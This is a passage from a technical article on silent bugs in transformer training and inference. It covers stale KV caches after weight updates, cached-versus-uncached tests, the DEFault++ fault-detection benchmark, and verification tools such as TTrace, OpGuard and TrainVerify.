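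Liu and colleagues measure the disagreement by averaging w − log w − 1 over the tokens. For each token, this quantity is zero when the probabilities agree and is otherwise close to half their squared relative difference. Their changes reduced the average from about 0.0003 to 0.00012 without slowing generation. If all tokens differed equally, the relative difference would have fallen from 2.4% to 1.5%. The benefit for the finished model is less certain. Storing the fading rate in 32 bits raised the average score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by 2.2 percentage points, but the paper treats differences below about 2 points as ordinary variation between runs.

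Some systems deliberately reduce the cache's precision. *KV4-RL* (2026) stores keys and values in four bits to speed up generation, while the trainer computes in bfloat16. The engine therefore reads rounded keys and values that the trainer never uses.

### Caches from before a weight update

Long answers can take minutes to generate, and waiting for the last one leaves GPUs idle. Many systems therefore update the inference engine's weights while it is still generating. The cache then holds keys and values computed with the old weights, but the next token's query comes from the new ones.

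Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, keep the old cache deliberately. To measure the effect, they saved a checkpoint after every step of training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics problems. They then generated texts of up to 2,048 tokens while switching from one checkpoint to the next, up to 32 steps apart, and compared the resulting token probabilities with those of the newest checkpoint. Their measure was the KL divergence,

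KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

which sums over all possible tokens y and is zero if the two sets of probabilities are equal. Keeping the cache gave only a slightly higher divergence than rebuilding it, at all three stages of training they tested. In full training runs, the model also learned as much per answer as with two conventional set-ups that finish all answers before updating. For short texts and an ordinary attention model, this is good evidence that the old cache does little harm.

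Liu and colleagues reached a different decision for software tasks, where one attempt can have 100 turns and 131,072 tokens. For each pair of checkpoints ten updates apart, they took 32 recorded attempts and cut each one after about 32,000 tokens. The new weights then predicted the next 512 trainable tokens from either an old cache or a rebuilt one.

| What came from the old weights | KL divergence from a rebuilt cache |
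|---|---|
| Keys and values only | 0.00038 |
| Running states only | 0.00035 |
| Both | 0.00072 |
| Nothing, but the text processed in two pieces | about 0.00013 |

The last row measures rounding alone, because both ways of processing the text are correct. Old keys and values therefore had about three times the effect of rounding, and a completely old cache had 5.7 times. Liu and colleagues discard the cache after each update and reprocess the retained text.

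It is unclear how much this helps learning, because they made three changes at once. After they rebuilt caches, aligned the arithmetic and distributed work better among the engines, their success rate on a small pool of 160 tasks rose from about 80% to 93% and later to almost 96%.

Both results could easily be right, since reinforcement learning usually changes the weights very little at each step. An old cache can do far more damage when the weights change more. *CacheReforge* (2026) studied old caches after updates to a model's adapters. In a controlled test with updates of a fixed size, the KL divergence was 0.0198 after one update, about 27 times the value that Liu and colleagues measured after ten, and 0.0749 after 32. Those 32 updates raised the model's score from 53.84% to 58.79% with a fresh cache but only to 54.75% with the old one, so using the old cache lost about four fifths of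 the improvement.

On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, larger updates raised the score from 7.07% to 16.36% with a fresh cache. With the old cache, the score was 7.01%, and an engineer who saw only that result would wrongly conclude that the training had failed.

The damage also depends on which weights changed. *CacheReforge* found the largest errors after updates to the value projection, unsurprisingly, since the cache stores values directly. The cache doesn't store queries, so changing a layer's query matrix leaves that layer's keys and values valid, though it can make those of later layers stale by changing their input. Changing only the last layer's query matrix would therefore make no cache entry stale.

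Current systems handle the cache differently after a weight update. *Motif 3* (2026) keeps it but discards answers more than one update old, and corrects the rest with recorded probabilities. *KV4-RL* rebuilds the cache, as Liu and colleagues do. Rebuilding takes extra computation after every update, which Piché and colleagues wanted to avoid. A team that keeps the cache on purpose can measure the approximation and correct for it, but when a bug leaves the cache uncleared, the numbers are the same and nobody knows to check them.

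### Comparing cached with uncached output

The standard test for a cache runs the same tokens through the model with and without it. In outline, for a text of n tokens of which the first p serve as the prompt:

```
full   = logits for tokens 0 to n−1, in one pass, no cache
cache  = keys and values from processing tokens 0 to p−1
for t = p to n−1:
    step = logits for token t, using and extending the cache
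    compare step with full at position t
```

Dropout must be off, and the program should feed in recorded tokens, not the ones the model generates during the test. With generated tokens, a rounding difference could change one token, and the two texts would diverge from there even without a fault. Comparing only the generated texts could also miss a fault, since they were identical in the first BERT example.

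The test finds a fault only if it creates the conditions for it. It needs texts of unequal length in one batch to expose padding errors, and a text longer than the sliding window to expose errors at the window's edge. To expose leaks between requests, it must run different requests both together and in sequence, and compare each with the same request run alone. For reinforcement learning, the weights should change partway through. When the test covers the engine, the engine must also generate token by token. Liu and colleagues compared their engine and trainer on 2.3 million recorded tokens with identical weights, but the engine processed each text in one pass, so the comparison missed rounding errors that build up during generation.

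The two sets of logits would be equal in exact arithmetic, but GPUs often use different routines for one token than for a whole text, and these add numbers in different orders. In bfloat16, logits between 8 and 16 can only be multiples of 0.0625. Two correct programs can therefore produce logits that differ by one such step, which changes the ratio of two tokens' probabilities by about 6%.

A tolerance wide enough for rounding can hide a real fault. The largest difference in the user's tiny BERT model, 0.0011 on an attention weight of about 0.25, is roughly one rounding step in bfloat16. The test was convincing evidence of a fault because it ran in 32-bit precision. An untrained model's distance vectors are small random numbers that hardly affect attention, but with trained weights the same fault changed logits by more than 3. It makes sense to test first in 32 bits with trained weights,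 where a logic error stands out from rounding, and then in the format the real system uses.

Liu and colleagues' comparison of one pass with two pieces is a basis for the tolerance in that second test, because it measures how far two correct computations differ on the same model and text. The margin can be narrow. If old keys and values throughout the model have only three times the effect of rounding, an old cache in a single layer could easily have a smaller effect than rounding. An average difference, like the training loss, can hide severe damage to a few tokens. The largest difference is also unreliable, because working programs can disagree completely on an occasional token.

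A mismatch between the cached and uncached outputs also doesn't show which one is wrong. In Google's Gemma 4, the last layers reuse keys and values from earlier layers, and the Transformers code passed them along through the cache. With the cache off, those layers couldn't get their keys and values, so the model produced garbage until Charly21r repaired the fault. The cached output was the correct one in this case. Fine-tuning programs often switch the cache off to save memory, so this fault could have affected the training loss, probably by making it start very high.

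Reinforcement learning already does much of this test, because the inference engine generates tokens with a cache and the trainer computes the probabilities of the same tokens without one. A team that records both sets of probabilities can plot the mismatch at every update, and a cache fault that begins during the run should appear as a rise. If the fault is present from the first update, the mismatch starts high and stays level, so the team needs a baseline from a correct system to recognize it.

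## Thousands of deliberately broken models: can internal measurements reveal the fault?

An engineer can find cache faults by comparing cached with uncached output, and leaking masks by changing a later token, but has to suspect the right part of the model before running either test. In *DEFault++*, Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) tried to build a detector that doesn't require the engineer to guess where the fault is. They deliberately broke small transformers in thousands of ways, recorded measurements inside each component during training, and taught a classifier to recognize faults from those measurements. They call the collection of broken and healthy runs DEFault-bench and the classifier DEFault++.

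### Fifty-two ways to break a small model

The benchmark uses seven models with 66 to 125 million parameters. Four are encoders, which read a whole text at once: BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each. Three are decoders, which generate text. These are GPT-2, a smaller version of it, and GPT-Neo-125M. The encoders learn five classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and the decoders learn to predict text from four collections. That makes nine tasks and 32 pairs of model and task.

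In software engineering, a mutation is a small, deliberate change to a program. Jahan and colleagues wrote 52 types of mutation in 12 categories, each modelled on a cause of real faults. Seven categories concern attention and come from the group's taxonomy. The other five cover embeddings, feed-forward layers, normalization, residual connections and the output layer. The categories divide into 45 root causes.

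Some mutations change stored weights before training starts, for example by multiplying a feed-forward matrix by a constant. Others intercept a computation at every training step. To make a causal mask leak, the program replaces a chosen share of the mask's minus infinities with zeros. The severity and the affected layers vary so that not all the faults are extreme. Each run has a single fault, and the researchers excluded runs that crashed.

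All runs fine-tune a released model, which changes the effects of some faults. GPT-2's query and key matrices, for example, were trained with the division by √d_k, so removing it immediately makes every attention score eight times too large. This fault may therefore be easier to notice in the benchmark than in a model trained with it from the first step, which could adapt.

### Five matched pairs

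A mutation may not change how a model performs, and a single comparison can mislead because training is random. *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) treats a trained network as one of many that the same program could have produced with other random choices. Jahan and colleagues therefore ran each fault with five random seeds and paired each faulty run with a clean run using the same seed.

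For each pair, they compared results on held-out data, using accuracy for encoders and log-perplexity, which is the average loss, for decoders. If the fault had no effect, each of the five differences would be equally likely to point either way. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of signs, and the p-value is the share of patterns that give a result at least as extreme as the observed one. When all five differences point in the expected direction, only the observed pattern qualifies, so

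p = 1/32 ≈ 0.031

which is below the usual limit of 0.05. If one difference points the other way, reversing its sign gives a more extreme result, so p is at least 2/32, or 0.0625, and the fault fails. A fault therefore passes only if all five differences agree. With four pairs, no fault could pass, because the smallest possible p-value would be 1/16.

Of the 1,955 encoder faults, 1,598 (81.7%) passed, as did 1,180 of the 2,141 decoder faults (55.1%). Including the healthy runs, this work took 54,850 training runs and about 27,000 GPU-hours.

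A fault with no effect has a one in 32 chance of passing. Even if all 1,318 faults that failed had no effect, only about 40 of the 2,778 that passed would have done so by chance, so nearly all the faults in the benchmark changed the results.

The five-pair test does not require a minimum effect. DeepCrime, an earlier system that the researchers adapted, does, according to *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity* (2025). Under the five-pair test, a fault that raises the loss by 0.0001 in all five pairs passes, while one that raises it by 0.1 in four pairs and lowers it slightly in the fifth fails. The lack of a minimum may help explain why faults in attention kernels had one of the highest pass rates among decoders, even though several of them only switch to a slower or less precise routine for the same formula.

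### The faults that the benchmark leaves out

Jahan and colleagues discarded the faults that failed because they could not tell whether those faults had changed the model's behaviour. The benchmark therefore leaves out the most silent faults, which have no consistent effect on held-out results. Every remaining decoder fault shifted the held-out loss in the same direction in all five pairs, so none has a normal held-out loss in the strict sense of matching a twin. The training loss may still fall smoothly, and the shift may be smaller than the variation between seeds, so someone with a single run could easily miss the fault.

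Weak faults often fail by chance, because all five paired differences must point the right way. If a fault's average effect equals the standard deviation of the differences, and the differences are normally distributed, each has an 84% chance of doing so, and the probability that all five will is 0.84⁵, or about 42%. That probability is 16% if the average effect is half as large and 89% if it is twice as large.

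The noise in a task therefore affects which faults enter the benchmark. In an earlier version of the study, only 25% to 32% of faults passed on LAMBADA, which tests word prediction from a long context. The researchers attribute this to large differences between seeds. On four of the five classification tasks, every fault in the smaller version of BERT passed.

With a graded score instead of a sharp cutoff, the benchmark could have kept weak faults and marked them as weak. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) computes such a score by training each broken model several times and estimating how likely a given test input is to expose the fault.

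The discarded faults probably include some harmless ones, some too weak to measure, and some that do damage only under other conditions. For instance, a cache fault that affects only text generation can't change a perplexity computed in a single forward pass. The benchmark contains only 18 cache faults, with five root causes.

The earlier version of the study counted the failed faults as healthy examples, which would have trained the detector not to flag them. Running the current detector on the 1,318 discarded faults would show whether internal measurements can reveal anything that held-out results do not.

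Jahan and colleagues selected the healthy half of the benchmark in a similar way. For each fault that passed, they added a healthy variant of the same model with another seed, another data order or slightly different settings. They dropped any variant whose results differed significantly from the original model's. Both halves therefore lack some ambiguous cases that a detector would meet in practice, such as a sound run with an unusual learning rate.

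Each example also averages the measurements from five seeds. An engineer usually has only one run. If the seeds vary independently, measurements from a single run are about √5, or 2.2, times as noisy as the five-seed average.

### What DEFault++ measures

Ordinary monitors treat the model as a whole, whereas DEFault++ records separate measurements for each component. One of them is the entropy of the attention weights in a row:

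H = −Σ w_j log w_j

The entropy of the attention weights is zero when one token has all the weight, and log n when the weight is spread evenly over n tokens (2.08 nats for eight tokens). Scores that are much too large push the entropy towards zero. If the queries are all zero, every score is zero and the entropy is at its maximum.

Other measurements of attention include the weight that falls on padding or on future tokens and the similarity between heads. For the QKV projections, the program measures how similar the queries, keys and values are to one another. It also measures how far training moves each component's weights W:

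u = ‖W_t − W_{t−1}‖ / ‖W_{t−1}‖

A value near zero means the component has stopped learning. The program also takes general measurements such as the loss, time per step and validation results.

Models differ in depth and runs differ in length, so the program summarizes everything into a list of fixed size. For encoders, it takes 15 measurements in every layer and reduces each to five statistics across the layers. It adds 21 measurements of gradients and updates and 10 of general behaviour, and reduces all of these to three statistics per epoch, or pass through the data. Two validation measurements join at that point, and a last set of five statistics covers the whole run:

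5 × (3 × (5 × 15 + 21 + 10) + 2) = 1,600 numbers

Decoders have 1,705, because the program also measures attention to future tokens and two properties of the cache.

### A graph of how faults spread

A fault in one component can produce the most abnormal measurements in another. A wrong query projection changes the attention scores, which change the attention weights, the head's output and the residual stream. Jahan and colleagues therefore gave the classifier a graph with an arrow wherever one component's output feeds another. The arrows follow from the transformer's formulas. For example, one arrow runs from the QKV projections to the attention scores, which use the queries and keys, and another runs from the projections directly to the attention output, which uses the values.

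A small neural network turns each group of measurements into a vector of 32 numbers. The program then averages each group's vector with those of its neighbours in the graph and applies a learned transformation. It does this three times, so information can pass along a path such as projections, scores, attention and residual stream.

Diagnosis has three steps. The classifier first decides whether the run is faulty. If so, it chooses a category, such as masking or QKV projections. Finally, it compares the run with the average training example for each root cause in that category and picks the nearest. The squared distance to a root cause is a sum over the groups of measurements,

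d = Σ_g ‖h_g − π_g‖²

where h_g is the run's vector for group g and π_g is the average vector for that root cause. The sum shows which measurements decided the matter. If the QKV group adds 1 to the distance from the chosen cause and 9 to the distance from the runner-up, it favours the chosen cause by 8.

To test these explanations, the researchers removed the two groups that counted most toward each diagnosis. This reduced the diagnosis's lead over the runner-up more than removing two random groups did. The explanations therefore reflect how the classifier decides, but the classifier could still rely on a side effect of the fault.

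### Detection scores and four older tools

Jahan and colleagues tested the classifier on pairs of model and task that it had not seen in training. It had seen the same models on other tasks, and they say that it needs retraining for a new model. They report the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall R (the share of faults that raise an alarm):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

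The evaluation compared DEFault++ with four older tools that were not designed for transformers. AutoTrainer and DeepDiagnosis use fixed rules to detect symptoms such as exploding gradients or an oscillating loss. DeepFD learns from correct networks and from networks deliberately broken with faults such as a wrong loss function or learning rate (*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, 2025). DEFault, an earlier system from the group that built DEFault++, learned from about 14,500 programs (*Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, 2025).

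| Tool | Method | F1, encoders | F1, decoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTrainer | five rules | 0.284 | 0.427 |
| DeepDiagnosis | eight rules | 0.338 | 0.482 |
| DeepFD | learned | 0.514 | 0.655 |
| DEFault | learned | 0.566 | 0.702 |
| DEFault++ | learned, with measurements per component | 0.826 | 0.909 |

The older tools had modest results on older kinds of network too. In *An Effective Data-Driven Approach for Localizing Deep Learning Faults* (2023), AutoTrainer identified 8 of 44 faulty models. *DeepFD* (2022) reports correctly diagnosing 52% of 52 faulty programs, compared with 27% for the best competing tool.

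But the gap in the table is probably too large. Half of the runs in the benchmark are faulty, so a tool that flagged every run would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. All four older tools score below that F1 on encoders, and three do on decoders.

The figures for the older tools also match those in the earlier version of the study to four decimal places. That version used a smaller benchmark of 3,739 examples, with unequal numbers of faulty and healthy runs, and a different F1 score, which averages the scores for the two classes. The researchers seem to have carried the old figures over. If so, the rows of the table are not comparable.

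The earlier version also reports the probability that a tool rates a random faulty run as more suspicious than a random healthy one. This measure doesn't depend on the tool's alarm threshold or on how many runs are faulty. DEFault++ scored 0.966 on encoders and 0.962 on decoders, compared with 0.861 and 0.903 for DEFault and 0.834 and 0.881 for DeepFD. The new system is still clearly better on this measure, but the older learned tools also do much better than chance, which would score 0.5.

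Detection seems to depend mostly on the measurements. Removing the graph lowered the F1 for detection only from 0.826 to 0.782 on encoders and from 0.909 to 0.890 on decoders. It lowered the F1 for identifying the fault's category more, from 0.850 to 0.742 on encoders and from 0.868 to 0.788 on decoders. A graph with random arrows was barely better than none, so the benefit comes from the transformer's actual layout.

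### When few runs are faulty

Most training runs are presumably sound, unlike those in the benchmark, and this makes alarms much less reliable. With equal numbers of faulty and healthy runs, the false alarm rate follows from the precision and recall. On decoders, these are 0.9125 and 0.9064, so the rate is

0.9064 × (1 − 0.9125) / 0.9125 ≈ 0.087

or 8.7% of healthy runs. Suppose a company trains 1,000 models and 5% of them are faulty. The detector would raise about 45 correct alarms on the 50 faulty runs and about 83 false ones on the 950 healthy runs. Only 35% of the alarms would be correct.

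Results are worse for encoders, where a precision of 0.8014 and a recall of 0.8520 imply a false alarm rate of 21%. The table shows the share of alarms that are correct at different proportions of faulty runs.

| Faulty runs | Correct alarms, decoders | Correct alarms, encoders |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in the benchmark) | 91% | 80% |
| 20% | 72% | 50% |
| 5% | 35% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 4% |

These figures assume the detector works as well on real runs as on the benchmark, which is optimistic given the discarded cases and the averaging over five seeds. The 5% fault rate is only an example, because nobody knows what share of real runs is faulty.

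An alarm that is correct 35% of the time is useful if the next step is a test that takes minutes, such as changing a future token, but it would be a poor reason to restart a run that had taken weeks. The absence of an alarm is more informative. In the example where 5% of decoder runs are faulty, only about 0.5% of the runs without an alarm would be faulty, although this applies only to the kinds of fault in the benchmark.

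A high detection rate can be misleading. Another tool, UMLAUT, flagged 43 of the 44 faulty models in *An Effective Data-Driven Approach for Localizing Deep Learning Faults* but diagnosed only 13 correctly. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) found that UMLAUT reported a faulty activation function for every program tested, whether or not the program had that fault.

### Easy and hard components

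Faults in the residual connections were the easiest to classify, with an F1 of 0.961 on encoders and 0.995 on decoders. Position faults also scored above 0.9 on both. The lowest scores were 0.741 for the wrong variant of attention in encoders and 0.718 for feed-forward faults in decoders. Jahan and colleagues suggest that feed-forward faults are hard to classify because their effects appear further along, in the residual stream and the normalization. Some scores are imprecise because they come from few examples, such as the 25 variant faults in encoders.

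QKV faults had a category F1 of 0.825 on encoders and 0.789 on decoders, and their root causes were the hardest to tell apart. One reason may be that a single label covers quite different faults, so the average of its examples may not resemble any of them. For example, the root cause "parameter initialization" includes setting the queries, the keys or the values to zero. Zero queries or keys make attention uniform, while zero values don't change the attention weights but remove the content that the weights are applied to.

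Across all categories, the F1 for root causes was 0.851 on encoders and 0.867 on decoders, about the same as for categories. The scores can be this close, even though a correct root cause requires a correct category, because they average over different classes. The later steps receive only the runs that the first step flags. If their scores exclude the faults that the first step missed, the share of all faults with a correct root cause would be about 67% on encoders (0.85 × 0.79) and 75% on decoders.

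### Eleven faults from real projects

The researchers also collected 20 repaired transformer faults from GitHub and reproduced 11. DEFault++ detected eight of these, assigned all eight to the right category and correctly identified the root cause of four.

One of the three misses was a cache fault that appeared only while the model generated text. DEFault++ measures cache behaviour during fine-tuning and doesn't follow the cache from token to token. Another was a fault in how a PyTorch attention routine checked the memory layout of its inputs, which doesn't show up in the measurements of the model. The third crashed before the program could record anything, so it was not a silent fault. Excluding it gives a fairer count of eight of ten.

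Ten faults are too few to estimate the detection rate closely, since eight successes are compatible with any rate between about 44% and 97%. Jahan and colleagues also ran the repaired version of each program but don't report the number of false alarms on those versions, so the test provides little evidence about precision.

DEFault++ assigned the wrong root cause to four of the faults it detected: two position faults, a cache fault and a variant fault. Some of these errors are debatable. In issue 19045, where BERT gave a new token the wrong position number, DEFault++ chose the label "indexing" and the correct label was "relative position", but either describes the fault reasonably well. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) found the same difficulty with older tools, whose accuracy always rose when the study accepted other repairs that worked equally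 well.

DEFault++ can also reach a correct diagnosis from puzzling evidence. In issue 103082, PyTorch's mask hid the most recent keys in the cache. DEFault++ correctly reported a masking fault, but the measurement it ranked as most important was attention to future tokens, which that mask doesn't reveal. The fault could have affected this measurement only if DEFault++ numbered the new tokens as though they began the text, and in that case the repaired version would be the one that appears to use future tokens.

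In issue 11903, LoRA adapters were attached to projections that the model no longer used. DEFault++ identified the correct root cause, with the projections and their updates accounting for 73% of the evidence. The measured updates to the unused projections were close to zero, which suggests that training left the adapters unchanged. However, LoRA freezes the original projection weights even in healthy runs, so this measurement reveals the fault only if it includes the adapters.

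### A study with 21 developers

Jahan and colleagues tested whether such diagnoses help people by asking 21 developers with transformer experience to choose repairs for four real faults. Participants saw a description, logs and measurements for each fault, and for two of the faults they also saw the diagnosis from DEFault++. Two versions of the survey swapped which faults came with a diagnosis, so differences in difficulty between the faults should largely cancel.

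Participants chose the correct repair 57.1% of the time without the diagnosis and 83.3% of the time with it. Each person answered two questions with the diagnosis and two without, so these rates correspond to 35 correct answers out of 42 with it and 24 out of 42 without it. The largest gains came from the position fault and the cache fault. DEFault++ had named the wrong root cause for both, but knowing which component to examine was apparently enough to help participants choose the correct repair.

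The study is small, and its participants, recruited through graduate-student mailing lists, academic networks and direct contact, worked from written scenarios instead of debugging. More importantly, all four diagnoses were correct about both the presence of a fault and its category. The study did not test how developers respond to a false alarm or a diagnosis that points to the wrong component. If only a third of alarms are correct, developers would face those cases more often than the kind the study tested.

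## What the cases share and which checks would have caught them

The table compares the main cases. The last column gives the least expensive check that would probably have exposed each fault.

| Case | Origin | In what sense the loss was normal | What revealed the fault | Delay | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention scores: no division by √d_k | code | falls smoothly; final gap to a twin may be within seed variation | no documented run | unknown | run both formulas on the same random queries, keys and values |
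| Causal mask: PyTorch ignored `is_causal` | code | would fall smoothly, perhaps slightly too low | not reported | not reported | change a later token |
| Mask for cached generation: wrong corner | code | same as without the fault | a user's worked example | not reported | process a text whole and in pieces |
| Relative attention off (DeBERTa) | configuration | falls smoothly; repeated runs would agree | an issue report | not reported | compare the settings with a released model's |
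| Queries and keys: flipped bits | injected hardware errors | falls smoothly; may be within seed variation | comparison with a clean twin | none, deliberate | compute queries and keys twice |
| Whole model: defective servers | hardware | close to a healthy twin's while the weights drift | comparison with a healthy server | none, known defects | repeat a deterministic job on another machine |
| QKV projections: unused adapters | code | falls, but no values reported | fine-tuning had no effect | not reported | list trainable weights without gradients |
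| Attention and feed-forward shards: equal seeds (SmolLM3) | code | falls smoothly; above a correct twin's in a smaller model | benchmark scores | 1 trillion tokens, about two days | correlate the shards before the first step |
| Saved adapters: missing shards (Resolve AI) | code | correct | memorization test | not reported | reload the file and compare weights |
| Normalization copies (BLOOM) | code | falls smoothly; no twin existed | work on another error | 10 days | compare the copies after every update |
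| KV cache: wrong distances (BERT) | code | same as without the fault | cached and uncached outputs differed | not reported | the same comparison, in 32-bit precision |

Most of these checks take seconds or minutes. But each tests a single property, so somebody has to think of it before the run.

### Difficulties that recur

Nobody trained a second BLOOM to compare with the first, and few teams could afford to train their largest model twice. A second copy can also have the same fault. Repeated DeBERTa runs would all lack relative attention, and all of BLOOM's data-parallel copies had the same error. Wen and colleagues point out that this is a particular risk when a framework first supports a new model, because every setting runs the same new code, so they take their reference for that code from the model's official release.

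How closely two correct runs agree depends on how much of their setup they share. Repeated runs of one job in the Amazon study differed by at most 0.02%. In *AutoParallel* (2026), which describes a tool that chooses how to split a model across GPUs, two Llama 3 8B runs started from the same weights and read the same data, but split the model differently across 32 GPUs. Their losses differed by 0.82% on average over the last 100 of 1,000 steps, about 40 times the maximum in the Amazon study. The SmolLM3 team had to make this noisier kind of comparison because its fault appeared only with tensor parallelism. Averaging over many steps helps, since that fault raised the loss consistently, while rounding can move it either way.

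The weights also adapt to many faults. A model trained without the division by √d_k, or with BLOOM's diverged copies, works properly only with the code that trained it. Correcting the code then raises the loss, so a correct fix can look like a new bug. An engineer can test for these faults by running a checkpoint through an independent implementation. If the loss jumps, the two programs compute different functions. This test would not have caught the SmolLM3 fault, because that model's checkpoint should give the same outputs in any correct implementation.

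A visible symptom rarely identifies its cause. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on a thousand or more GPUs at ByteDance in which the gradient norm triggered an alert after more than 3,000 steps. Experts spent five days changing settings and swapping GPU routines without success. The cause was a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of parallel operations. It corrupted a few rows of the embedding table when rare patterns of tokens occurred. When the loss first differed from a correct run's, the difference was only 0.00001.

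Other faults are in things the loss doesn't measure, such as caches and saved files. The loss can also be averaged correctly but over the wrong tokens. Wen and colleagues found 32 silent problems, and the largest group, 11, was in the tokens or loss masks of the training data. Another five were in the state restored after a restart, and five were in checkpoint conversion.

### How much difference rounding can explain

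Comparing tensors inside the model avoids much of the dilution in the loss, but it requires choosing how much difference to accept, because even correct programs differ by rounding. Between 1 and 2, bfloat16 can store only multiples of 1/128, so rounding can change a number by up to 1/256, or about 0.4%.

These errors build up through the layers. Suppose each layer of a 32-layer model adds an error of 1/256 and passes earlier errors on at the same size. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is about √32/256, or 2.2%. If they all point the same way, the total is 32/256, or 12.5%. A 1% threshold would then raise false alarms in the deeper layers of a correct model, while a 5% threshold would miss a fault that made every output of a layer 3% too large.

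No single threshold suits every tensor. Zhou and colleagues note that a difference of 0.0001 may be acceptable in the logits but may signal a serious bug if it appears in the loss or a normalization constant.

A check that measures only the relative error of a whole tensor can also miss severe damage to a few rows. If one row in 1,000 has an error with the same norm as the row itself, the relative error of the whole tensor is √(1/1,000), or about 3.2%. If one row in 100,000 does, it is 0.3%, which is less than a single rounding step can cause.

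Even so, relative error is much more sensitive than a comparison of gradient norms. In the earlier DeepSeek-V4-Flash example, the eightfold gradient in one small group of weights raised the total norm by only about 0.03%. The relative error of the gradient would be 7 × √(1/100,000), or 2.2%, which is about 70 times as large.

Wen and colleagues set their threshold from measured noise. They train the first layers of a model for one step and compare the gradients with those of the official implementation, which runs in 32-bit precision on a CPU. They compare one group of weights at a time, such as attention or the experts. For each group, they measure the relative error between two runs of the same recipe and between 16-bit and 32-bit runs of the official implementation. A group fails if its relative error against the official implementation is more than four times the larger of these two noise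 measurements.

The error was at most 3.44 times the noise in runs without a known defect, and at least 4.35 times in steps that failed because of a known defect. That margin is narrow, and the 4.35 figure excludes any defect too small to fail the check.

### TTrace: comparing one step with a single-GPU reference

TTrace (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) runs one training step of a distributed program and the same step on a single GPU, then compares the results throughout the network. It estimates the expected rounding error separately for each tensor.

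Both programs have to start from the same numbers, although one holds whole tensors and the other holds shards. TTrace gives matching tensors the same name and derives a random seed from that name. It generates each whole tensor from the seed and gives every rank its slice. During the step, it records layer outputs, gradients and updated weights, then joins the shards back into whole tensors. Joining them also checks whether ranks that should hold the same numbers agree.

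To set the tolerance, TTrace runs the single-GPU program again with a random change to the input about as large as a rounding error. The resulting change in each later tensor indicates how much the network enlarges or shrinks such an error. If a tensor in the distributed program differs from its single-GPU counterpart by far more than that change, TTrace reports a fault.

The method assumes that layers don't greatly enlarge small errors. Jiang, Fu and colleagues prove that this is likely for a newly initialized transformer layer. Under further assumptions, the expected relative error after L layers is of the order

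L · ε

where ε is the relative rounding error of the number format. For the gradient of layer l, the bound is of the order

C^(L + 1 − l) · ε

where C limits how much one layer can enlarge an error in the backward pass. The result depends heavily on C. Across 32 layers, a C of 1.05 allows an error to grow about fivefold, but a C of 1.2 allows it to grow more than 300-fold. Measurements are therefore more useful than the theorem for setting a threshold. In tests with models of up to 128 layers, rounding errors stayed within a small multiple of ε, while the errors from two real faults were around 100ε.

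TTrace detected all 11 known faults that the researchers reproduced from Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, and TransformerEngine, NVIDIA's library of transformer layers. They then tried many combinations of parallel settings on the latest releases and found three new faults, which NVIDIA confirmed. In one, the program failed to synchronize normalization weights under sequence parallelism. In another, it computed wrong attention gradients when it split a text across GPUs.

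TTrace took 54 seconds to find the embedding fault that took more than six hours to show in the loss. The error was large in the first few layers, but the correct layers after them reduced it, so comparing only the final outputs would have been less sensitive. To locate an error, TTrace can also overwrite the inputs of each part of the network with the same generated values in both programs, so that errors from earlier parts don't carry over.

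A single-GPU reference version of a model may contain the same mathematical mistakes as the version being tested. If both omit the division by √d_k, their outputs match, and comparing them does not reveal the error. The reference must also fit on one GPU. For larger models, Jiang, Fu and colleagues suggest moving some of the work to the CPU or letting the reference use parallel methods already tested or proved correct.

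Comparing only one step may also miss a fault. In the small reproduction of BLOOM's fault, clipping began only at the second step, so comparing the first step would have found nothing. TTrace would probably miss SmolLM3's equal seeds too, because it supplies the starting values itself.

### OpGuard: requiring an exact match

Zhou and colleagues avoid tolerances by requiring tensors to match bit for bit. Their system, OpGuard, records fingerprints at operations that every implementation of a model should have, such as linear projections, normalizations and attention blocks. It then lines up the records of two runs and reports the first operation where they differ.

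An exact match requires the same input data and random seeds, and GPU routines that give repeatable results. Many programs already offer these settings, but engineers have to find and combine them. Zhou and colleagues could then match runs whose code differed by several changes, and even runs on different frameworks. The faulty run doesn't have to be repeatable, because OpGuard needs only one recording of it and one reference run.

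In eight months at ByteDance, OpGuard helped engineers diagnose 20 production faults, including 11 difficult, long-standing cases. In a separate mode, it detected more than 21 cases of silent data corruption.

The first mismatch is strong evidence of an error only if the two runs should have been identical. A harmless change in the order of addition also breaks an exact match, so an engineer still has to examine the operation. If both runs have the same fault, they match and the comparison misses it.

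### TrainVerify: proving that a distributed plan matches the model

A test covers only the inputs that somebody tries. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, instead prove that a plan for distributed training gives the same results as the original model for every possible input. They represent both as graphs in which each node is an operation and each edge is a tensor. The graphs cover a whole training step, including the backward pass, the gradient norm and the update. If f is the original model and g the distributed plan, the system has to prove

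g(x) = f(x) for all x

For example, suppose the original model computes the matrix product x₁w₁ + x₂w₂. In the distributed plan, rank 0 computes x₁w₁, rank 1 computes x₂w₂, and the ranks must add the results. If the plan omits the addition, rank 0 continues with x₁w₁ alone. TrainVerify passes both formulas to a solver, a program that looks for values that make them differ. The formulas differ when x₂ and w₂ are both 1, so the proof fails and the engineer gets a counterexample.

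The formulas use real numbers, which have no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't matter and the comparison needs no tolerance.

For a full language model, such formulas would be far too long to solve, so TrainVerify divides both graphs into short stages. For each stage, it assumes the inputs match and proves that the outputs do too. The stages form a chain from the first input to the final gradients, and the solver can work on many of them at once.

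TrainVerify also shrinks the tensors. A large matrix product repeats the same calculation for every entry of its output, so TrainVerify can check a few entries instead of all of them. Wherever the original calculation adds numbers, the reduced one must keep at least two numbers to add, or the addition would disappear from the formula. Lu and colleagues prove that a result for the small tensors then holds for the full-sized ones.

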